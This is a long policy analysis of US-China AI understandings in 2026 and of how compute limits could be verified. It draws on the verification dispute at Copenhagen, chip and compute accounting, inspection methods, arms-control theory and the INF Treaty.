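The broadest version of the understanding would cover a single drone's choice of target, while the narrowest covers only the start of an operation. VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the understanding, so there is no text to settle which version the leaders meant. They did issue a written declaration that day with President Putin of Russia, on reducing nuclear risks.

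Even a written version would be hard to check. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after three seconds has taken part in the decision, and a foreign government would see the same missile launch however the decision was made. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders could come to rely on such recommendations under the pressure of war.

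It is unclear whether the AI dialogue met in November as planned. Analysts had expected a session around the Shenzhen summit, but Xinhua mentioned none in its account of the leaders' meeting, and Bessent described only what the leaders had agreed. Officials may have met without announcing it. The Chinese commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, a new joint body on tariffs, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

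| Date | Understanding | Where it appears | Provision for checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | People control any decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' accounts | None |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments' accounts | None |
| September 2026 | A channel for incidents | Both governments' accounts | None; each side decides what to report |
| November 2026 | People take part in major military decisions | Bessent's interview | None |
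| November 2026 | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's news conference | None; no details published |

### What each government says about rules and speed

Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. Before Xi's visit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

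By 20 November Trump had softened his position. At a White House news conference he joked that super intelligence (SI) "may be too super" and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. Trump can support a deal between two countries and still oppose global regulation. But he also said that day, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

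Chinese officials prefer broader institutions. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" but wanted the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called on governments to respect one another's sovereignty when supplying AI and said all countries have an equal right to develop it. China also called for risk-based testing of AI but did not provide for foreign inspectors. So Beijing supports international rules in principle but has not offered to let outsiders check its laboratories. Washington objects to the rules themselves, partly on grounds of sovereignty, which China also invoked in 2009.

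Neither government has proposed slowing AI development. Trump said China also wanted to leave AI alone, but in public Xi spoke of both developing AI and keeping it under control. Some American politicians want a slowdown. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, called for Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency".

Washington tries to slow China by restricting sales of advanced chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened these rules again and limited Chinese companies' access to chips in data centres abroad. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade economist, told the Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argued that the United States is ahead, but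 China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

### What a check would have to establish

Researchers have nevertheless worked out, mainly in two studies, how the two governments could check limits if they ever agreed on them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that favours an international halt to the most advanced AI work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It is a working paper from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and had not been formally peer reviewed.

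Most proposals for checking AI commitments start from computing. Developers train a large AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it over many rounds of calculation. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes. The largest models need tens of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. A government can count these chips more easily than lines of code because they are expensive, they use a lot of electricity, and only a few companies can make them.

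Baker's team divided the work of verification into four questions:

- Did the developer build the declared models in the way it claims?
- Are the declared results of safety tests genuine?
- Does the operator's account cover everything that the known data centres did?
- Does anyone have hidden data centres, or large numbers of chips spread over many places?

The proposed methods address different parts of this list, and the access they require ranges from none to placing devices inside another country's most closely guarded computers.

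### Declared data centres and chips

Each government would first declare its data centres, the buildings that house large groups of computers, and the number and type of chips in each. Like an emissions inventory, this list would be only as reliable as the evidence supporting it.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Several data centres can work together on one model, and a covert site may be hard to find, but few factories make the chips. After inspectors count the chips at the factory or at a declared site, they need only check that none goes missing. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls could make this easier by concentrating the chips in fewer countries.

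A chip could also show roughly where it is by answering signals from servers in known places. If it replies to a server within 5 milliseconds, it is at most about 750 kilometres away, because the signal cannot travel faster than light. This requires a secret key inside the chip, and a well-equipped government might extract the key and fake the replies. Chips already in use would need a second processor to use this method.

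The American restrictions make a register harder to build in two ways. Bessent said that China was buying few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, because it was trying to develop its own. If that continues, a register of Nvidia's sales will cover a shrinking share of China's computing power, and only Beijing will be able to list the rest. Chinese officials also have little reason to give the United States a full list of China's chips while Washington is trying to limit how many it has.

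### Observation from outside

A government can look for large data centres without anyone's permission. Satellite images show the buildings, their substations and their cooling equipment. Analysts can use the size of the equipment to estimate how much electricity a site can draw, and company announcements and planning documents often help. Infrared images may show whether a site is giving off heat.

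Baker's team treats satellite images and open information as supplements, too weak to verify an agreement alone. A satellite image cannot show which chips are inside a building or whether they are training a model, answering customers' questions or processing something unrelated to AI. National intelligence agencies can add intercepted communications, computer intrusions and human sources. The team counts this intelligence work as one of its six layers of verification, which are largely separate ways to detect a violation. States already do this work for arms control, but the findings are hard to share with other countries and the methods are adversarial, so the suspected country can dismiss the evidence.

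### Inspectors on site

Foreign inspectors could visit declared data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leaves. Scher and Thiergart thought that governments could start this immediately, since it needs no new technology. But governments would have to accept the visits, and inspectors would still learn little about how operators use the chips.

Baker's team proposes two further layers that rely on what staff know, whistleblower programmes and interviews, and considers both fairly simple to set up. The value of both depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or disciplined those people are. A Chinese engineer who told American inspectors about a secret project could be prosecuted for espionage, and an American who told Chinese inspectors probably would be too. Interviewers might also misuse lie-detection technology.

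Inspectors could also limit what a site can physically do. Chips must exchange far more data during large training runs than when answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, for example, 128 chips communicate quickly among themselves while allowing very little data in or out. The site could then serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think this needs only minor changes to existing equipment. Inspectors would need to enter the building but not read the operator's code, which makes the idea attractive to companies with secrets to protect.

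### Records of what the chips did

Counting chips shows the most computing a data centre could have done, but inspectors need records to learn what it did. Under "compute accounting", an operator logs what its chips are doing and then shows that the working time left unaccounted for is too little for a forbidden run.

Inspectors could check the log by repeating part of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training. An inspector would choose one interval, rerun the calculation from its starting copy, and compare the result with the copy saved at the end of the interval. Rerunning a small sample takes far less computation than repeating the whole run, and the developer cannot know in advance which part the inspector will choose.

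The rerun must take place on computers that both governments trust not to leak the model. Scher and Thiergart say such a shared facility would be difficult to set up. Baker's team adds that researchers still need better ways to detect data or code that an operator has prepared specifically to pass the check.

The other three of the six layers would collect the records automatically:

| Layer | How it works | Main difficulty |
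|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | The chip runs only approved software and keeps a protected record of its work | Each side must trust the other's chip supplier; some existing chips may need replacing |
| Devices on the cables between chips | A device that both sides have examined reads the traffic and compares it with the declared work | Nobody has yet shown how to confirm from the traffic that a site did only the declared work |
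| Sensors such as power meters | Inspectors compare electricity use with the declared work, and rerun a sample of that work | They must estimate how much power honest work should use |

The records could contain trade secrets or military information, so the team wants them analysed on protected computers that release only the answer. The team also worries about abuse, because devices that can read the activity of every large data centre, or switch chips off, would give great power to whoever controls them. It suggests limiting checks to projects that use thousands of chips for several months and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

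### What is ready

| Method | Access it needs | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and public information | None | In use, but supplementary |
| National intelligence | No permission | In use, with uncertain results |
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Entry to data centres | Could start immediately |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Staff who can speak safely | Could start soon, with uncertain results |
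| Limits on data traffic between groups of chips | Entry to data centres | Minor changes to existing equipment |
| Chips that report their location | New chips or added processors | Needs better protection against tampering |
| Devices on cables, power sensors | Equipment inside data centres | Needs years of research |
| Protected records inside chips | Secure chips from a trusted supplier | Unsolved security problems |
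| Rerunning samples of work | Computers that both sides trust | Nobody has built a shared facility for it |

The verification methods that governments could use now depend on foreigners entering buildings or questioning staff. Less intrusive methods need technology that does not yet work well enough against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they studied are years from use, but that inspectors with enough access can often do the same job, so governments with sufficient political will could verify many agreements soon.

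Baker's team found a plausible answer to every practical problem it identified, but most of these answers are untested, and the team expects that people could get around the hardware methods until research progresses further. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test one version of a secure device attached to AI chips in under two years. Timetables in this field deserve some caution, since Baker's team wrote in 2025 that engineers still had to design or find suitable devices for reading the traffic between chips.

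### A training run counted like an emissions inventory

A worked example shows how far counting can go. Where an emissions inventory multiplies fuel by an emission factor, an estimate of training compute multiplies the number of chips by their speed and the time they spend working:

operations = number of chips × top speed × share of top speed achieved × seconds

An operation is one addition or multiplication. Suppose that a data centre draws 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 American homes, and uses 1.4 kilowatts for each chip, including the rest of the computer and the cooling. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, but reaches only 35% of that on average because it spends time waiting for data. The site trains one model for 90 days:

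chips = 100,000 kW ÷ 1.4 kW ≈ 71,000

seconds = 90 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 million

operations = 71,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶

These values fit the H200. Nvidia lists its top speed as about 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. An eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or nearly 1.3 per chip, and adding a tenth for cooling and losses brings this to 1.4. The 35% is also plausible, since Meta reported about 40% for the largest version of Llama 3 in 2024.

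Governments have used thresholds of this size. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a wider risk to society if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the example's estimate, the site would have gone well over both thresholds.

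An analyst outside the building would have to guess several of the inputs. The next table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were, with results in units of 10²⁶ operations:

| Assumption | Lower case | Result | Higher case | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity the site draws | 80 MW | 1.6 | 120 MW | 2.3 |
| Power per chip | 1.7 kW | 1.6 | 1.2 kW | 2.3 |
| Share of top speed | 20% | 1.1 | 50% | 2.8 |
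| Length of the run | 60 days | 1.3 | 120 days | 2.6 |
| All four together | | 0.5 | | 5.2 |

The extreme cases differ by a factor of more than ten, but the four guesses are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, the usual way of combining them gives a range of about 0.9 to 3.3. The estimate could then be half the true figure or nearly twice it, a much wider margin of error than the 15–20% American scientists gave for China's carbon dioxide emissions in 2009.

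Even the lowest case is almost five times the European threshold, so an outsider could be confident that a 90-day run like this one had passed it, but not that it had passed 10²⁶.

Chips vary too, just as coal does. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips, estimated in 2025 that a system of 384 Huawei Ascend 910C chips used about 559 kilowatts and could perform 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. Nvidia's Blackwell systems are much more efficient. With a tenth added for cooling and losses, and the 90 days and 35% unchanged, 100 megawatts would give:

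| Chip | Operations per second | Power per chip | Chips on site | Operations in the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.78 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 kW | 62,500 | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.0 kW | 50,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ |

A fixed limit on electricity would allow an American site with Blackwell chips about two and a half times as much computing as a Chinese site with Huawei chips. An agreement that counted operations would have to specify whether it meant 8-bit or 16-bit ones, because an H200 can do twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers.

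Inspections would remove some of this uncertainty. If inspectors identified the chips and counted 71,000 of them, the calculation would no longer need to rely on electricity. The length of the run and the share of top speed at which the chips ran would still be unknown, leaving a range of 0.7 to 3.7 × 10²⁶ that only records of what the chips did can narrow.

Those records can also show what a data centre's electricity was used for. Burning a tonne of coal always releases carbon dioxide, but a data centre can use 100 megawatts for three months without training anything, so the figure of 1.9 × 10²⁶ is an estimate of what the site could have done. In 90 days its chips provide about 154 million chip-hours, where a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. At 50% of top speed, a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 56 million chip-hours. If the operator can prove that at least 99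 million went to other work, the site did not complete such a run alone. Inspectors should assume the higher efficiency of 50% because an operator with something to hide would try to achieve it.

The word "alone" matters because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, so an account has to cover every site that could have contributed. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may need to monitor data centres with as few as 5,000 chips. This would greatly lengthen the list and add many sites that do ordinary commercial work.

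### Why a count of operations may say little about a model

Sceptics of such limits argue that even a perfect count measures the wrong thing. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relation between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations would take

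10²⁶ ÷ 2³ ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁵

two years later, after three halvings. Epoch's range was 5 to 14 months, which would put the figure somewhere between 4 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁵. A limit that once caught the most capable models could soon miss others just as capable, and governments would have to lower it repeatedly, each time by negotiation.

A developer can also improve a model after its initial training. Further training on selected examples often takes far less computing power than the original run, and a model may solve harder problems if its operator lets it compute more for each answer. Scher and Thiergart focus on initial training but acknowledge that agreements may also have to cover these later stages.

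Some dangerous models may be small from the start. Biden's order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA, a thousandth of its general threshold. The 100-megawatt site could perform that many operations in a little over an hour. Satellites and power meters would not detect that hour of training, and most data centres could do the same work over a longer time.

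The case for counting computing power is that it gives inspectors a place to start. The most capable general-purpose models have generally taken the most computing power to train, and developers have to buy and house the chips before they can train anything. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND paper, and Leonie Koessler had argued in 2024 that governments should use a compute threshold to pick out models for closer examination, but not as the sole basis for deciding how risky a model is. A threshold that quickly becomes outdated can still serve this purpose. It works less well in a treaty that forbids training runs above a fixed size, because a government could comply while its models became more capable than those the treaty was meant to prevent.

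Baker's team accepts in its paper the sceptics' main point, that proving a model stayed under a set number of operations does not establish that the rule reduces the danger. But the team's framework covers more than limits on size. Inspectors would use the chips' records to identify the model, data and code, then run agreed tests on them. A rule could require, for example, that developers measure how much a model would help someone build weapons of mass destruction, and reduce any unacceptable risk before releasing the model widely.

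The two governments would test each other's models without seeing inside them by running each model in a protected part of a chip that accepts only code both have approved. Each would see the result without learning the other's secrets. They would also have to confirm that the model under test was the one the developer actually uses. Scher and Thiergart expect simple versions of this technology soon but doubt that existing chips could withstand attacks by a well-funded state. They also warn that the science of testing models is at an early stage, so an authentic result might still miss an important ability. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent proposed could help with this, even if the two governments never agree on inspections.

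## Which lessons of Copenhagen hold for AI agreements between rivals

Comparisons of climate policy with AI policy have mostly not examined how rivals check each other's promises. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes tradable permits for large training runs, modelled on the European Union's carbon market. He argues that outsiders can verify computing much as they can measure carbon at a smokestack. But governments mostly calculate emissions from fuel records, and operators keep those records themselves, as they do computing logs, so the comparison is less reassuring than he suggests.

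In Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio wants to combine the Paris Agreement's voluntary, regularly updated pledges with the testing and limits of nuclear treaties. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a blog post by someone who has spent most of their career working on climate change, argues that campaigners were wrong to write China off after Copenhagen, though its author would still want verification. None of the three pieces examines the 2009 dispute over who checks whom in detail, so the five lessons tested here are inferences from the Copenhagen record.

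### Why a government asks for checks

Observers interpreted the American demand for verification in Copenhagen as a wish for assurance, as something to show voters at home, or as a way to shift blame onto China. A government can make the same demand for all three reasons, so Chinese officials had some grounds both for taking it at face value and for suspecting a trap.

The side demanding verification can also misread a refusal. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors before the 2003 war. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept inspectors away from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the office that handled both weapons secrecy and his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials nevertheless took the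 obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

Baker and colleagues note that an AI treaty could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, as in nuclear non-proliferation. This would deter stonewalling, but a government that kept inspectors out to protect military secrets would look the same as one hiding a forbidden training run.

The lesson may be weaker for AI because the need for assurance would be greater. Americans' safety in 2010 did not depend on China's coal figures, so Obama could accept a vague procedure. A government that had stopped its own companies from training larger models would badly need to know whether its rival had done the same. The rival could also test how serious a demand for access was by asking for equal access in return. In the 1980s, that prospect led American officials to drop a demand of their own.

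### Wording that protects sovereignty

The promise to respect national sovereignty helped Wen accept the Accord, and it also let each government describe the text as it liked. The Center for American Progress wrote that all reductions were subject to international consultation, and quoted a New York Times editorial that described China as "accepting verification". But in the text, China had agreed to verification only by its own authorities. The drawback became clear years later, when foreign experts twice asked China for the gap between its two energy calculations and both times received only an upper limit.

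The weak wording still led China to publish reports it had never published before, and six years later the Paris Agreement subjected every country to expert review. The AI understandings of 2026 are at an earlier stage. Bessent has given three versions of the rule on military decisions, so both governments can claim to comply.

Technology might allow checks on AI to be both unintrusive and strong. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work. A developer hands over a short string of characters computed from its model, data and code. The string reveals nothing about the originals, but anyone who later has them can confirm that they match it. The developer then sends the originals, encrypted, to a data centre that both governments have built and secured together. A program there tests whether the work followed the rules and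 releases only the result.

Harack and colleagues think states cannot yet verify each other's compliance with rules on data-centre computing, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. Climate diplomats had six years to turn "consultations" into "review", and the problem they were regulating changed slowly. AI is changing faster, so an agreement with equally vague wording could be out of date before anyone strengthened it.

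### Duties on one side only

China accepted expert review only once the Paris Agreement applied it to every country. This suggests that reciprocity makes verification easier to accept. But reciprocity may not have been the only reason China changed its position, because the agreement also let each country choose its own target.

The United States currently restricts which AI chips China may buy but offers no comparable limit on itself. Baker and colleagues suggest a possible trade in which China would let inspectors confirm how Chinese buyers used exported chips, and the United States could replace some blanket bans with narrower rules. American companies would then sell more chips to China. But the inspectors would still visit only Chinese sites, and Bessent has remarked that China is buying few of the chips it can already get, which suggests that the offer may not be worth much to Beijing.

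Identical inspections can burden one state more than another. Coe and Vaynman compare a state with a free press and civilian-owned sites to one whose government conceals most of its affairs and whose military owns the relevant factories. The same visit would reveal little that wasn't already public about the first state, but a great deal about the second. China is closer to the second, so it could reasonably see equal inspections as a heavier burden on itself. The United States has a different worry, because its leading companies may have more valuable models to lose. The governments could adjust for these differences by choosing which sites inspectors visit, but each would then argue that the other had kept its most important sites off the list.

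### What outsiders can already see

A government does not have to negotiate for information that it can collect without permission. In 2009 satellites could not measure carbon dioxide well enough to be much help, although air measurements later exposed Chinese emissions of the banned gas CFC-11. Arms control offers better examples. Coe and Vaynman found that states at conferences in the 1920s and 1930s agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see the work. States failed to limit aircraft at the same conferences because factories could switch quickly from making civilian planes to making military ones. Inspections could have caught the switch, but the British government feared that they would reveal how small its military stocks were.

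Satellites later played a similar role. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in 1964 but succeeded in the SALT I talks. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellite surveillance, which had improved by then.

Large data centres are hard to hide and slow to build, so two governments could limit the number of very large sites, or the electricity they use, with little need for inspectors. But they could not limit what the sites do, because the same chips can answer customers' questions one month and train a model the next.

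A limit on electricity would be crude. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, point out that states want to restrain military uses of a technology without giving up valuable civilian ones, and most work in large data centres is commercial. The limit would also push developers towards training one model across many smaller sites. Harack's team assumes that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency. If they can, the limit would miss the training runs it was meant to catch.

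### A deal between two states

Six objecting countries were enough to stop the COP from adopting the Accord. By the Cancún conference a year later, some people were suggesting moving climate talks to smaller groups such as the G-20, according to The Nation's *Climate Clash in Cancún*. The United States and China also worked bilaterally. Four years after Copenhagen, South China Morning Post's *China, US agree to work together on warming* reported their agreement on joint action, along with concern that they might block global cuts. Their November 2014 pact included joint work on carbon capture and clean energy, but BusinessGreen's *Seven key lessons from the US-China Climate Pact* said its targets did not go far enough.

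Bilateral talks did not settle the question of verification, however. In November 2009 Obama and Hu promised "full transparency", which the Center for American Progress called perhaps the most important and most overlooked achievement of their summit. Within a month, their negotiators were arguing about what it meant.

The consensus rule is hardly an obstacle to an AI agreement, since Washington and Beijing can sign one without other countries' consent. A more serious problem is that the two governments do not control everything they would need to check. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), and companies can rent computers in other countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would limit training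 by tracking chips, therefore proposes a coalition led by the United States and China instead of a pact between the two alone.

A deal between only Washington and Beijing would leave out the countries that blocked the Accord. But if Keohane was right that relative gains matter most between two players, leaving out other countries would also make the rivalry harder to put aside.

### Where emissions and AI differ

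A Chinese power station's coal records reveal little that an enemy could use, but an inspector in an AI data centre might learn where the chips are, how guards protect them, what the military uses them for and, at worst, how to steal the model.

Violations of an AI agreement would also be harder to reverse than excess emissions, and the harm could come sooner. A country that emits 100 million tonnes too much carbon dioxide one year can largely make up for it by emitting 100 million tonnes less the next, because warming depends mainly on the accumulated total. A forbidden AI training run produces a file that the developer can copy quickly. Its government can order it to delete the file, but nobody can prove that no copy survives. Inspectors could still limit the model's large-scale use, because it needs chips to run. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial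 Intelligence* adds that the greatest climate risks lie decades ahead, while some AI experts expect catastrophic risks within several years.

Concern about relative gains explained little of what the two governments did in Copenhagen, but it may explain more of a dispute over AI. Palacio writes that both the United States and China believe that falling behind would leave them militarily, economically or politically vulnerable. A freeze on training would preserve an American lead that China hopes to eliminate, while a limit high enough for China to catch up would end that lead. This disagreement would remain even if each government could fully verify what the other was doing.

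### When a check endangers the state that admits it

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains how effective verification can make an agreement impossible. They ask why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, when arms races cost money and both sides should prefer a deal that leaves the balance of power where the race would have left it. They argue that fear of cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

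In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other watches. Let *t* be how likely monitoring is to catch cheating early. The watching state needs *t* to be high enough that cheating does not pay. The watched state needs *t* to stay low enough that the inspectors do not learn so much about its defences that their government would do better to break the deal and attack, or to arm more effectively. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

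lowest *t* that deters cheating ≤ highest *t* that is safe to allow

Suppose the inspecting state needs an inspection level of at least 40% and the watched state will accept at most 70%. Any level between the two will work. If cheating starts to bring an advantage sooner, the minimum might rise to 80%, and no level will then satisfy both states. The same happens if the watched state moves its secrets into the inspected buildings and the maximum it will accept falls to 30%.

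When inspections reveal nothing else of military use, the model predicts that a deal is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. Copenhagen fits this prediction poorly. Emissions records had little military value and a rough check was enough, but China still refused foreign verification of the actions it paid for itself. Its main reasons were sovereignty, status and its reading of the 1992 convention, none of which the model includes. An AI agreement would probably have to overcome those objections as well as the military one.

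AI also differs from the weapons in the model, which give a state only a stronger bargaining position. Training a large AI model can earn a great deal of money, so two governments that agreed to stop training such models would save less and give up more than two that stopped building missiles.

### How the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inspections

Rivals have accepted intrusive checks at least once on a matter of great military importance. In December 1987 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and inspectors from each side had visited the other's sites.

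Satellites alone could not verify this ban, because the missiles were small and crews could move them at night on mobile launchers. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Soviet negotiators refused, believing that the Americans wanted to study other Soviet weapons. American officials then worked out what Soviet inspectors might learn about American stealth technology, radar and industrial processes, and concluded that they could not accept their own proposal. The CIA recommended doing without inspections.

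Coe and Vaynman describe two changes in the second round, from 1985 to 1987. The Americans asked for access to only one missile factory and found a sensor that could show whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet political leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections mostly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspectors might embarrass the army but would hardly change the balance of power.

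In the talks on the 1987 INF Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union settled the limits while they were still arguing about inspections, so better verification removed the last obstacle. At Copenhagen, leaders settled the wording on verification, but several other obstacles remained and they never agreed on binding limits.

The treaty's checks were imperfect and temporary. In testimony quoted by Harack and colleagues, US Secretary of State George Shultz told the Senate in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but he judged that the treaty's layers of procedures were enough. The right to inspect expired in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and left the treaty in 2019.

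AI has no equivalent yet of the detector that told two similar Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who give this example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that experts could check such a measurement against an objective standard, while nobody can yet measure whether an AI system will prove harmful. Inspectors could still count chips or operations, which are physical quantities. The closest equivalent to the missile detector would be a device on the cables between chips that reports only whether the site did its declared work. Harack's team thinks engineers could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months, but the unsolved problem of reading the traffic could delay them.

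### One pact, checked in two ways

Suppose the United States and China agree to declare every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, including the developer, site, chips, dates and total operations. The pact does not limit the size of runs. A company then trains a model with 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, using 71,000 chips for 90 days at the 100-megawatt site described earlier.

In the first version, the two governments copy the consultations and analysis that China went through after Copenhagen, with a report every two years and written questions from foreign experts. The experts could find inconsistent figures. For example, a report might list the correct chips and dates but only 0.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Those chips could have performed 5.5 × 10²⁶ operations at top speed, so the reported figure would be 11% of the maximum, far below the usual 35% or so. The experts would ask why, but if officials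 answered that the chips had spent two thirds of their time serving customers, the experts could not test the answer.

If the government left out the run, the experts would have nothing to recalculate, and a satellite image of the site would not show whether the run had taken place. Any answer would also come late. If the procedure took as long as it did for China's first climate report, Epoch AI's estimated rate of progress implies that another developer could by then build an equally good model with about an eighth of the computing, and would not have to declare it.

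Consultation would still have some value. If both governments reported honestly, each would learn roughly what the other was building. A false report would leave a written record that a defector or a leak could later contradict.

In the second version, inspectors visit every data centre with more than 5,000 chips, count the chips and check the operators' logs by rerunning random samples of the work. An efficient run of 10²⁶ operations would take up about 36% of the site's chip-hours over the 90 days. If the operator logged those hours as other work, each randomly chosen sample would have a 36% chance of hitting a false entry. The chance that ten samples all miss is

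(1 − 0.36)¹⁰ ≈ 1%

This assumes that a rerun always exposes a false entry. If it works only half the time, the chance of escaping detection rises to about 14%. Either chance is low enough that it would deter most cheating at a declared site.

Inspectors would do worse at hidden sites. A hidden site with 5,000 such chips would need about 22 months to perform 10²⁶ operations, but ten of these sites working together without losing efficiency could do it in just over two months. Unless inspectors tracked chips from the factory, they would need a tip from an intelligence agency to know where to look.

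Definitions would cause trouble in both versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, an industry body's guidance on counting training compute, accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. Under that rule, a developer could count a run of 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations as 0.99 × 10²⁶ and not have to declare it. It could also avoid declaring a model by training it in two stages, each below the threshold, unless the pact counted them together.

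| What happens | Consultation | Inspection |
|---|---|---|
| A declaration contains inconsistent figures | Experts would probably notice | Inspectors would probably notice |
| An operator logs a large run at a declared site as other work | Not detected without a leak | Probably detected, if reruns work |
| A developer splits a run into two stages | Not detected | Detected if inspectors can compare saved copies of the model |
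| Several hidden sites train one model together | Not detected | Detected only with chip tracking or intelligence |
| A small model turns out to be dangerous | Not detected | Not detected |

Neither version would show the governments what a declared model can do. MIRI, which also published Scher and Thiergart's study, warns in its *Summary* (2026) that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them.

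The inspection version would also require each government to admit foreigners to the buildings where its companies keep their most valuable models. Harack and colleagues suggest reducing the risk of such visits before any talks begin by keeping AI data centres away from military equipment and other sensitive sites. Each government could do this without the other's agreement.
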